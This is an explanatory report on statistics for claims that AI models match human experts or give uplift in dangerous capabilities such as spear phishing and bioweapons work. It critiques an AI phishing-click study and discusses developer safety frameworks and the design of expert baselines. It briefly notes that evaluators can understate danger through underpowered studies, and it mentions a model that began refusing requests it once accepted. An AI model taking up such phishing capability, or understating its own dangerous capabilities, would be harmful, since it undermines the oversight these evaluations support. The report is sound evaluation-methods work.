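# Statistical standards for claiming that an AI matches human experts in dangerous capabilities

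## Why "no significant difference" does not mean "as good as an expert"

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause serious harm, such as attacking a computer network or working with a dangerous pathogen. AI companies and government institutes run these evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. A raw score means little on its own, so evaluators usually compare it with human performance. In one common design, skilled humans attempt the same tasks as the model. Their measured performance is the human baseline, and an evaluator who concludes that the model matches it is making a parity claim. In another design, one group of people works with the model while a comparison group has only other resources, usually the internet. The difference in what the two groups can do is the model's uplift.

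Evaluators compare two groups, often find "no statistically significant difference", and then report that the groups are the same. This conclusion does not follow from the result. Medical researchers faced the same problem decades ago, when they needed to show that a cheaper or safer treatment worked as well as an established one, and most of the methods they developed also apply to AI.

### A phishing experiment with 101 people

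Spear phishing emails are tailored to the recipient and try to get them to click a harmful link or give away a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared AI-written spear phishing with the work of human experts. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and assigned them at random to four groups. The control group received ordinary spam, slightly adapted. The expert group received an email that humans had written according to published advice on persuasion. For the AI group, an automated tool searched the web for information on each recipient, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, wrote a personal message. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but the researchers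 could correct them before sending. The researchers recorded who clicked the links, which were all harmless.

| Group | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (spam) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The team concluded from the matching percentages that the automated attacks "performed on par with human experts". A significance test would have suggested the same conclusion.

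Such a test assumes a null hypothesis, here that both kinds of email have the same true click rate, unless the data count strongly enough against it. The test yields a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. For the AI and expert groups, p is about 0.98. Because the calculation assumes that the two rates are equal, it can't give the probability that they are, so this result doesn't mean there is a 98% chance of equality. If the AI emails had a true click rate 15 percentage points lower than the experts' emails, they would still match or beat them about one time in seven in groups of this size.

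### What the study could have detected

A significance test can indicate a difference where none exists (a false positive, or type I error) or miss a difference that does exist (a false negative, or type II error). The 0.05 threshold limits the false-positive rate to 5%, but it does not limit the false-negative rate. Keeping false negatives rare depends on the study's design, above all the number of participants. Power is the probability that a study reaches its intended conclusion when a stated effect is real. For a study that looks for a difference, power is one minus the false-negative rate.

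Heiding and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 100 to 125 participants for 80% power to detect what they described as a large effect. A large effect is reasonable to expect between spam and a well-aimed email, but much less so between two well-aimed emails, which is the comparison the parity claim depends on. If the experts' true click rate was 54%, groups of 24 and 26 people would give an 80% chance of a significant result only if the AI's true rate were as low as about 17%, not far above the rate for spam. The test would have missed a 20-point shortfall roughly seven times in ten, and a difference that large would matter to both attackers and defenders.

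A confidence interval gives the same information in a more useful form. It is a range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated confidence level: a 90% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 90% of repeated studies. For a difference between two click rates, the usual approximation takes the observed difference and adds and subtracts a multiple of its standard error:

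1.645 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 24 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 26) ≈ 0.23

The observed difference is practically zero, so the 90% interval runs from about 23 points in the experts' favour to about 23 points in the AI's. (The 90% level is customary for the formal equivalence tests later in the report. At 95%, the interval widens to 28 points either way.) If experts get 54% of recipients to click, the data are compatible with an AI that gets anywhere from 31% to 77%. Statisticians call such a result inconclusive because the interval includes both differences that matter and differences that do not.

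By contrast, the AI emails beat the control email, which was ordinary spam, by 42 points, with a 90% interval of roughly 23 to 61. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The study was large enough to show that a language model could write phishing emails that work far better than ordinary spam, but several times too small to show that the model matched an expert.

The journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), adds a 95% interval to each group's click rate (the table above gives the values implied by the counts) and keeps the phrase "on par". But a parity claim requires a narrow interval around the difference between click rates, which separate intervals do not provide. Two wide intervals that overlap are a sign of imprecision.

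### One email for all the experts

In addition to the sample size problem, the experiment compared an AI that tailored each message to its recipient with experts who did not. Everyone in the expert group got the same email, written by the researchers, inviting them to join an interdisciplinary research project. The researchers class it as semi-personalised, meaning that the writer knows roughly where a person studies or works. The AI tool tried to use each person's recent projects and collaborators. To estimate costs, the researchers separately did the tool's whole job by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes each, but they did not test emails of that kind on the expert group.

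That probably made the AI look better, since personalisation tends to help. In Heiding and colleagues' follow-up questions, about 40% of respondents in the AI groups said that personal details had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the expert group. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated 35 AI-generated emails and were less suspicious of the more personalised ones (rank correlation of −0.49).

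Another accident may have worked in the opposite direction. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting error turned the whole closing passage into one large link. Heiding and colleagues report in the journal version that eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 who got the email as intended, five clicked, or 38%. The AI would have been 15 points ahead of that figure. Heiding and colleagues correctly note that the effect of the error is not statistically significant and may be noise. But with so few emails, the lack of significance is no reason to think the error was harmless.

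Finally, only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, either by claiming their gift card within a week or by clicking. Some of the rest may never have opened their email. People who don't read a message can't respond to its quality, so including them lowers every group's click rate and shrinks any difference between the groups. A bigger sample would have narrowed the interval, but it would not have fixed this problem or the reliance on a single expert email.

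### Later evidence on phishing

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and its 2024 click rate is no guide to what current models can do, but later publications still repeat the parity claim. A Reuters report reprinted by Carrier Management (2025) described Heiding's work as showing that chatbot emails can be "just as effective" as human ones. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on phishing aimed at senior staff, cites the four click rates as evidence of "comparable" effectiveness. Neither passage mentions the width of the interval.

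*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) has since found a gap in a much larger experiment. The researchers worked with a German university that was giving its staff of about 7,700 phishing awareness training. They sent AI-written spear phishing emails to 3,310 employees and human-written ones to 100. The human author, a senior security researcher, used the same public information as the models and had five minutes per target for research and two for writing. Of the 99 human-written emails that arrived, 24 drew a click (24.2%), compared with 10.0% of the AI-written emails and about 4% of generic phishing emails. The difference between the human-written and AI-written emails is statistically significant, with a 90% interval of about 7 to 21 percentage points.

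These figures do not refute the earlier ones. Czybik and colleagues deliberately used small models that an attacker could run on a private machine, and they call their AI click rate a lower bound. They had also warned the staff in advance that phishing tests were coming. Still, a gap of 14 points is one that the 2024 experiment could easily have missed, since it lies well inside the 23 points that its interval allowed. (Measured as a ratio the two results do conflict: the human emails in Germany did 2.4 times as well as the AI's, and the 2024 data are hard to square with a ratio that large.)

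Other comparisons have produced different results. In a survey of earlier work, Czybik and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Heiding and others with 112 participants, in which GPT-4 emails reached click rates of up to 44% and expert-written ones up to 79%. They also describe a study by Bethany and others at a university, with more than 9,000 participants, which found that AI-written emails could match human ones. The result seems to depend on the model, the human and how much each knows about the target. One pair of matching percentages from 50 people cannot support a general claim about AI and experts.

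### Absence of evidence

The classic statement of this error is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), published in the *British Medical Journal*. Altman and Bland objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it had found no significant difference between treatments. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, but they wrote that such trials usually show only "an absence of evidence of a difference".

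"No significant difference" would come close to meaning "as good as an expert" if trials were large enough to detect the differences that matter. Altman and Bland cited a review of 71 trials with p above 0.1 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If the treatments had differed in effectiveness by as much as 50%, only 30% of those trials would have had at least a 90% chance of detecting it. Their clearest example is a trial that compared a drug, octreotide, with an injection procedure for bleeding veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the difference they considered clinically worthwhile had been real, they would have had a 5% chance of a significant result, which is about the chance that a test at the 0.05 level gives when there is no difference. They nonetheless declared the treatments equally effective. Their 95% interval included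 differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points, and the phishing experiment's interval is even wider.

Altman and Bland also described the harm this error can do. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs (mostly streptokinase) after a heart attack, only five had found a significant effect, but pooling all 24 showed that the treatment reduced deaths by 22%. Most of the trials had been too small to show this benefit, so doctors went a long time without appreciating it.

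Evaluators can still gather evidence of similarity. No finite study can establish that two click rates are exactly equal, but a large enough one can show that they differ by less than an amount fixed in advance. The formal tests for this, covered in a later section, reverse the usual burden of proof by assuming that a meaningful difference exists unless the data rule it out.

### An error that cuts both ways

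When a model is compared with experts, treating "not significant" as "equal" overstates what the model can do. The less statistical power a study has, the more likely it is to miss a real gap. If experts solve five of ten tasks and a model solves two, the model trails by 30 percentage points, yet an exact test gives p = 0.35. An evaluator following common practice can then report no significant difference from expert performance. With a hundred tasks per side and the same success rates, the difference would be clearly significant. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because experts are expensive and expert baselines are usually small.

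A developer that cannot rule out expert-level performance can reasonably treat a model as expert-level, since exaggerating a dangerous capability at least errs on the side of safety. But the developer should say that it is acting out of caution rather than present parity as a finding. If evaluators declare parity while the model is still 20 points behind, they cannot report it as a new finding when the model catches up.

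In an uplift study, the same reasoning makes a model look safer than it is. In a hypothetical trial, 25 people attempt a hazardous task with the internet alone and 25 attempt it with a model's help as well. Five succeed in the first group (20%) and nine in the second (36%), which gives a p-value of about 0.2. A developer could write that the model gave no statistically significant uplift, and many readers would understand that it gave none. But the 90% interval for the change in success rate runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 37, and a gain of 37 points would nearly triple the number of people who can do the task. Here too, a smaller trial makes it easier to report no significant uplift, and the people who pay for the trial may want to report that.

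Altman and Bland anticipated this use of the argument. They thought it was usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence in its favour, because the default is to go on as before. But where public health is at stake, they doubted that a lack of evidence is "a valid enough justification for inaction". Their examples included pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible spread of BSE from cows to people, at a time when officials could still truthfully say there was no clear evidence of harm. They advised anyone who hears such a statement to ask first whether there are any data at all and, if there are, to look at the size of the association and its confidence interval instead of a p-value. They thought that how hard to search for evidence against a link should depend on how serious the effect would be and how many people are exposed.

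## Stating the claim and choosing the null hypothesis

A significance test can provide evidence against its null hypothesis but can't prove that the null hypothesis is true. An evaluator who wants to establish a claim therefore has to use its opposite as the null hypothesis and collect enough data to reject it. Five claims come up in dangerous-capability evaluations, and each needs its own null hypothesis.

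In the table, Δ is the margin, the largest difference that the researchers treat as too small to matter. They set it before seeing the data. For the three claims about experts, the interval is for the model's success rate minus the experts'. For the two claims about uplift, it is for the success rate of people with the model minus that of people without it.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | What the interval must show |
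|---|---|---|
| The model matches experts | The model is worse than experts by Δ or more | Lower end above −Δ |
| The model falls short of experts | The model is better than experts, equal to them, or worse by no more than Δ | Upper end below −Δ |
| The model is equivalent to experts | The model is worse or better than experts by Δ or more | Both ends between −Δ and Δ |
| Access gives material uplift | Access adds Δ or less | Lower end above Δ |
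| Access gives no material uplift | Access adds Δ or more | Upper end below Δ |

A 90% interval leaves out 5% on each side, so comparing one end of it with the margin amounts to a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Unlike these null hypotheses, the usual one is that there is no difference at all, and rejecting it shows only that some difference exists. If the interval for uplift runs from 1 to 6 percentage points, the model helps, but perhaps too little to matter. If the interval for a model's shortfall runs from 1 to 4 points and the margin is 5, the model is statistically significantly worse than the experts but still matches them for practical purposes.

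A model matches experts if it performs at least as well as they do, but it is equivalent to them only if it is also not much better. Equivalence is therefore the wrong claim for most safety purposes. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that leading models had surpassed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. Such models would fail an equivalence test because they are too capable. To decide whether a model has reached expert level, evaluators need only the lower end of the interval.

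### One interval, two unproved claims

Failing to establish one claim does not establish its opposite, because the two claims depend on different ends of the interval. In the hypothetical uplift trial described earlier, with 25 people in each group, the 90% interval ran from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 37. Suppose the researchers had set a margin of 10 points. They couldn't claim material uplift, because the lower end is below 10, and they couldn't rule it out, because the upper end is above 10. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 11 to 21 points, and the trial would establish material uplift.

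The 2024 phishing experiment was even less conclusive. Its interval extended about 23 points either way, so with a 10-point margin it could not show that the AI emails matched the experts' email, fell short of it, or were equivalent to it. In the German university study, the interval put the human-written emails 7 to 21 points ahead. This would show that the AI fell short if the margin were 5 points. With a 10-point margin, it would show neither a material shortfall nor a match, although the difference is statistically significant.

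Reporting only "significant" or "not significant" hides these distinctions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials that measure what AI does for its users, asks researchers to state in the abstract whether a trial tests superiority, noninferiority or equivalence, or is exploratory. Researchers who do this can't easily present a failure to detect uplift as a finding of safety.

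### What the safety frameworks ask for

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, which describes the capabilities at which a model would need stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including Amazon's. The table below covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also applies to Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI's is the oldest of the three, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a separate document on complying with California law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

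| Threshold | Wording | Claim it needs | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Material uplift | None |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Matches experts | None for performance |
| Anthropic: AI research, by substitution | "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers | Matches experts | Cost within a factor of 5 |
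| Anthropic: AI research, by acceleration | "double the rate of progress" | Material uplift | 2 times |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Material uplift | None |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | Like giving each researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Matches experts | None |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical (one of two routes) | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Material uplift | 5 times |
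| Google: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | "uplift in reference scenarios" that adds expected harm at severe scale | Material uplift | None |
| Google: cyber-attack | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Material uplift | None |
| Google: automated AI research | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" improving its AI | Matches experts | None; costs "approximately comparable" |

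The frameworks' numerical thresholds all concern the speed or cost of AI research. Anthropic defines a doubled rate as making two years' progress, measured at the baseline rate, in one year. The new rate must also be double the fastest Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions, and it must be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling. For weapons and cyber-attacks, the frameworks use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "sufficient", so evaluators must choose a margin themselves. The footnotes to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons include numbers, but these describe a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. They help define the experts but don't specify how closely a model must match them.

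The starting point for measuring uplift also varies. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold lets the comparison team use the best AI models of 2023. An experiment whose control group uses today's internet, which contains AI-written material and AI-assisted search, may therefore measure a smaller uplift than it would under OpenAI's or Google's definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticises the many thresholds that refer to human capabilities or expert-level work without specifying whether the humans in the baseline have AI assistance. CSIS recommends that an evaluation name the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources that the actor already has. A model that adds little for a state laboratory may add a great deal for a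 novice, so a claim of "no material uplift" is meaningful only if it specifies the actor.

None of the thresholds in the table requires equivalence. OpenAI's full wording for the High level of self-improvement uses the word "equivalent", but a model more useful than a mid-career engineer would presumably meet it too. The thresholds also don't require evidence that a model falls short of experts or gives no material uplift. A developer needs those claims to show that a model is below a threshold, and the frameworks differ on whether it has to show that.

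### Who carries the burden of proof

On one view, a model should be presumed safe until someone shows that it is dangerous. The null hypothesis is then that the model gives no material uplift or does not match experts, and safeguards follow only when the data reject it. This is appealing because it follows the usual scientific rule that whoever claims an effect must demonstrate it. Supporters can also point out that heavy safeguards block legitimate biologists and security researchers, delay useful products and give an advantage to less careful competitors. Since no study can rule out every conceivable route to harm, a developer that had to do so might never release anything.

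Google comes close to this view, treating the risk as acceptable if its assessment "indicates" that a model has not reached any of the listed capability levels. OpenAI similarly allows its internal Safety Advisory Group to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability when automated tests stay below levels chosen in advance. The group can also ask for deeper research, and it is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how robust the tests were. Both companies add some caution: Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to go off before a model reaches a critical level, and OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. These buffers do little if the test is too small or too noisy to detect a dangerous model.

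That weakness is the main argument for treating a model as dangerous until someone shows that it is safe. The null hypothesis is then that the model matches experts or gives material uplift. A small, imprecise study fails to reject this hypothesis, so the developer has a reason to pay for a better one. One of Google's lower capability levels already has this form. A model reaches it if, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

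In practice, the burden of proof often shifts to the developer once a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for external deployment of a model that has reached a critical level. Both require evidence of safety only from developers that have already accepted that their model is dangerous without safeguards, so most of the dispute is about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

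Anthropic's experience with its AI research threshold shows how hard it can be to prove that a model has not crossed it. When it released a risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model had not crossed the threshold then in force, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised not to rely on those assessments alone and to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This seems a sensible way to handle the burden of proof. A developer can admit that it has failed to prove safety if the consequence is writing a report. The pressure to find the model safe would be much stronger if the consequence were halting development.

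The current version of the threshold includes a number, but Anthropic did not need a significance test to conclude that it had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. A forecast can justify precautions before any experiment could confirm it, but it is a different kind of claim from the five in the table, and a confidence interval for current performance cannot test it.

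### Letting the costs set the error rates

The choice of null hypothesis determines which error the conventional 5% cap applies to. If the null hypothesis is that a model gives no material uplift, the cap applies to false alarms. If the null hypothesis is that the model does give material uplift, the cap applies to missed dangers, and a small study produces more false alarms rather than more missed dangers.

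Neither cap has to be 5%. A developer that acts on the result of a test can expect a cost of

P(dangerous) × P(missed danger) × cost of a missed danger + P(not dangerous) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

and should choose the cut-off that makes this sum as small as possible. Suppose that 20% of people can do a hazardous task with the internet alone, and that a model either makes no difference or raises the success rate to 40%. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous in this way, and it judges a missed danger to be 20 times as costly as a false alarm. It runs a trial with 80 people in each group and adds safeguards if the group with the model does better and the two-sided p-value is below a chosen cut-off.

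| Cut-off for p | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed danger | Expected cost (false alarm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.25% | 49% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 19% | 0.4 |
| 0.26 | 13% | 4% | 0.2 |

Under these assumptions, the best cut-off is about 0.26, far looser than any journal would accept. The developer would add unnecessary safeguards to about one harmless model in eight to catch 96% of the dangerous ones. The conventional 0.05 would be best if a missed danger were only about twice as bad as a false alarm, and 0.005 would be best only if a false alarm were nearly six times as bad as a missed danger.

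Real decisions are more complicated because uplift comes in degrees, nobody knows the initial probability or the harm from each kind of mistake precisely, and a developer may have options between doing nothing and imposing full safeguards. But people who use the calculation and disagree about the cut-off have to say whether they disagree about the probability of danger or about how harmful the mistakes would be.

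### The case for 0.005, and its price

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science and guard against false negatives more than false positives, because missing a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. OpenAI had suggested in 2024, when discussing its own biology trial, that false negatives may be the more serious error. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a significance threshold of 0.05 with at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern. They also recommend equivalence tests in place of claims of "no significant difference", and lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, because strict ones can hide real risks.

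Their error rates are more cautious than common practice but less lopsided than you would expect from their argument. With a two-sided test, they allow up to a 5% chance of missing the target effect and a 2.5% chance of falsely finding uplift. They give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect of concern, but a study planned around that figure could easily miss a twofold improvement.

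By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, recommends a threshold of p below 0.005 for novel claims about the effects of AI, which Benjamin and colleagues proposed for science more generally in 2018. The reasoning is that early studies set precedents in a young field, that researchers have many choices in how they analyse data, and that deployment decisions may depend on the results. The guidelines allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also recommend reporting exact p-values and intervals, and describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of sorting it into significant and non-significant.

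This is a reasonable standard for a published claim that AI improves people's performance, because a false positive can mislead later researchers for years. The guidelines cover trials in any field, including teaching and office work. But the standard is dangerous as a trigger for safeguards, because a study with 80% power at the 0.05 level has about 50% power at 0.005. It would miss a real effect of the expected size about half the time instead of one time in five. Researchers can restore 80% power by recruiting about 70% more people, and the guidelines tell them to allow for the stricter threshold when they plan the sample. Combining that threshold with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues want would increase the trial in the example above from 80 people per group to about 200, and few uplift studies are that large.

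The effect of a strict threshold also depends on the null hypothesis. If a developer's new claim is that its model gives no material uplift, the null hypothesis is that it does. A one-sided threshold of 0.005 then limits to one in 200 the chance of wrongly clearing a model whose uplift reaches the margin. In this case, a stricter threshold protects the public, but it leads to more false alarms or requires a larger trial.

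## Choosing the human experts and checking the test

Three of the five claims in the previous section compare a model with "experts". An evaluator who makes one of these claims has to say who the experts are and how they worked, and check that experts score higher than beginners on the test. If they don't, almost anyone who takes the test will seem to match the experts.

### Who counts as an expert

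"Expert" can mean anyone with a graduate degree in the field, or one of the few people who have done the exact task. Years of experience are only a rough guide to skill. A professor who last worked in a laboratory ten years ago may be worse at rescuing a failed experiment than a doctoral student who runs that type of experiment every week.

Cost often determines whom researchers recruit. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a study led by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One of them was studying AI in legal work and recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Recruitment is harder in research on misuse, because researchers cannot recruit real attackers and rely instead on students and professionals, whose motives and constraints are different.

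Working conditions can matter as much as credentials. In the German phishing study, the human author had seven minutes per target, far less than a determined attacker might spend. Experts paid a flat fee have less reason to persist with a hard problem than experts paid a bonus for each correct answer. People who normally look things up or ask colleagues will do worse offline or alone. A developer could make it easier for an AI to match the experts by rushing and isolating them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, therefore asks developers to publish how many experts took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had.

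How an evaluator summarises the experts' scores can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose ten security engineers attempt the same 100 tasks and solve 30, 34, 40, 44, 48, 50, 54, 58, 62 and 80 of them. A model solves 52. For simplicity, assume these are true success rates rather than estimates, and that the margin is 10 points.

| Comparison | Experts | Model's lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
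| Average expert | 50% | +2 points | Matches |
| Best expert | 80% | −28 points | Falls short |
| Tasks that at least one of the ten solved (invented figure) | 93% | −41 points | Falls short |

The relevant row depends on the claim. OpenAI's "mid-career research engineer" sounds like the average professional. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to world-leading specialists, so a model that matches the average biologist could still be well below it. The last row only roughly approximates a team. Real teams can do better by combining ideas, or worse if members talk each other out of the right answer.

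The highest score in a group of experts tends to overstate that expert's ability, because it partly reflects luck. If ten experts all had exactly a 50% chance of solving each task, and each attempted 20 tasks, the top score would average about 67%. An evaluator who wants to compare a model with the best expert should choose that person from earlier results, or retest the top scorer on new tasks.

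### Assay sensitivity

Even with the right experts, a tie can be meaningless if the test can't distinguish strong performance from weak. Drug regulators know this problem well. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". The document is the US edition of an international guideline, ICH E10, which the European Medicines Agency still cites in its draft *Guideline non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*.

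Doctors have good evidence that standard antidepressants work, yet well-run trials often fail to show that they beat a placebo, partly because many patients on placebo improve too. If a new drug ties with a standard one in such a trial, the standard drug may have had no visible effect there, and a placebo might have tied with it too. Similar results therefore don't show that a trial could detect a difference between drugs, as a result favoring one drug would.

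A test of AI can lack assay sensitivity because it is too easy or too hard. If experts score 92% and novices 90%, a model that scores 91% has matched the experts, but this isn't evidence of expertise because the novices have matched them too. The same problem arises on a very hard test if the experts score 6% and the novices 4%. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary in an online magazine, reported that OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 78% on a test of laboratory protocols called ProtocolQA, against an expert average of 79%. To interpret this result, we also need a novice score. The tie would be impressive if educated people with no biology training scored 30%, but almost worthless as evidence if they scored 75%.

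The guideline offers two ways to establish assay sensitivity. Researchers can point to earlier trials of the same design that reliably separated the standard drug from a placebo, and show that they ran the new trial equally well. Or they can add a placebo group to the new trial. Few dangerous-capability tests have a long enough history for the first approach, so evaluators should normally take the second and test a group of novices alongside the experts. The novices should get the same tasks, time, tools and pay as the experts, and the graders shouldn't know whose answers they are marking. If the experts do not clearly beat the novices by more than the margin, the evaluator should not claim parity from that test, whatever the model scores.

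Uplift studies need a different check, which is to add a third group who get help from a human expert. If that group does no better than the internet-only group, the study probably could not have detected a helpful model either. The FDA gives similar advice for trials that aim to show that a drug does not cause a side effect. It advises researchers to include another drug that does cause it.

### Mistakes that make groups look alike

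Most problems in a study shrink the measured difference between the groups, and a larger sample does not correct this. Suppose that experts succeed at 60% of tasks and a model at 40%. If graders reverse one mark in five at random, they will record about 56% and 44%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. If instead a third of the experts give up at once and score nothing, the experts' average falls to 40%, the same as the model's. Poor adherence has a similar effect in an uplift study. If a fifth of the people with access to the model ignore it, and a fifth of the internet-only group secretly use it, a true gain of 20 points shrinks to about 12.

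The FDA separates these mistakes from errors that only add random variation, such as an imprecise but unbiased measurement. Random variation widens the confidence interval. Both kinds of error help an evaluator who relies on "no significant difference". If the evaluator instead has to show that a model is not worse than experts by more than the margin, a wide interval makes this harder, but a shrunken gap still helps. Better statistics therefore solve only part of the problem. The rest depends on how carefully the researchers run the study, and the guideline warns that they have less incentive to be careful when they hope to find no difference.

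Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, show how hard it is to avoid every such mistake. They compared biology novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. They could not rule out secret use of AI by the internet-only group, but argued that hourly pay with no bonus for performance gave people little reason to cheat. Paying them this way also gave them little reason to try hard. The models helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the other, a long virology exercise, novices scored 53% with the models and 58% without. The researchers suspect that this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which provided much of the help that a model might have given. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

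The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expect cheating to be a bigger problem in uplift studies than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. They suggested lending participants locked-down laptops, keeping the two groups physically apart, and offering an amnesty at the end so participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. They also said that companies update their models without notice, so participants given AI in a three-month study may not all be using the same version. One interviewee saw a model start refusing requests that it had previously accepted.

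### When experts disagree about the answers

An unreliable answer key also makes groups look alike. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyse tests in which the "correct" answer is whatever most experts chose. They assume that each expert gives the majority answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *p*. An expert's expected score is then *p*, while the expected score from guessing is 50%.

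If experts agree with the majority 90% of the time, a new expert will beat a guesser by 40 points on average and has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100. If they agree only 60% of the time, the expected lead is 10 points, and the expert's chance of reaching 80 is about one in 60,000. A 10-point lead falls within a 15-point margin, so a test using that margin would count the guesser as matching the expert.

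Elangovan and colleagues found this pattern in 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had set the answer key by majority vote, and three others had taken the test. The researchers gave the same X-rays to AI models and calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a reader misses real findings or reports false ones. For enlarged hearts, the three test-takers scored 0.68 overall and Google's Gemini 3 scored 0.66, which looks like parity. On the X-rays where the vote had been unanimous, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 lower than the test-takers. For tubes, wires and other devices, the test-takers' score fell from 0.98 when the vote had been unanimous to 0.72 when it had been three to two. The models scored about 0.76 on the X-rays with split votes, slightly higher than the test-takers.

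Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for questions with high and low agreement, and consider this critical when overall scores are below 80%. This is good advice for any test with an answer key based on opinion, although dividing the data leaves some of the groups of X-rays very small. Disagreement among experts is a much less serious problem when the result can be observed directly, as in many cyber-attack tests, where the model either gets into the target system or doesn't.

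Answer keys written by experts can also hide a model's superiority. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim gives the example of asking grandmasters to grade a chess program's moves. This would have measured progress well for decades, but once programs became stronger than the grandmasters, the grandmasters would have marked some of the best moves as mistakes. Chess programs can show their strength by winning games, but a model that gives better laboratory advice than the people who wrote the key may lose marks for it. A model that ties with experts on a disputed key could therefore be worse or better than they are.

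### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025, is one of the best-known comparisons of AI with biologists. Its questions are about what went wrong in a virology experiment or what to do next. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test, recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference, according to its blog post *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. They needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had just under six years on average. They wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories, and other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

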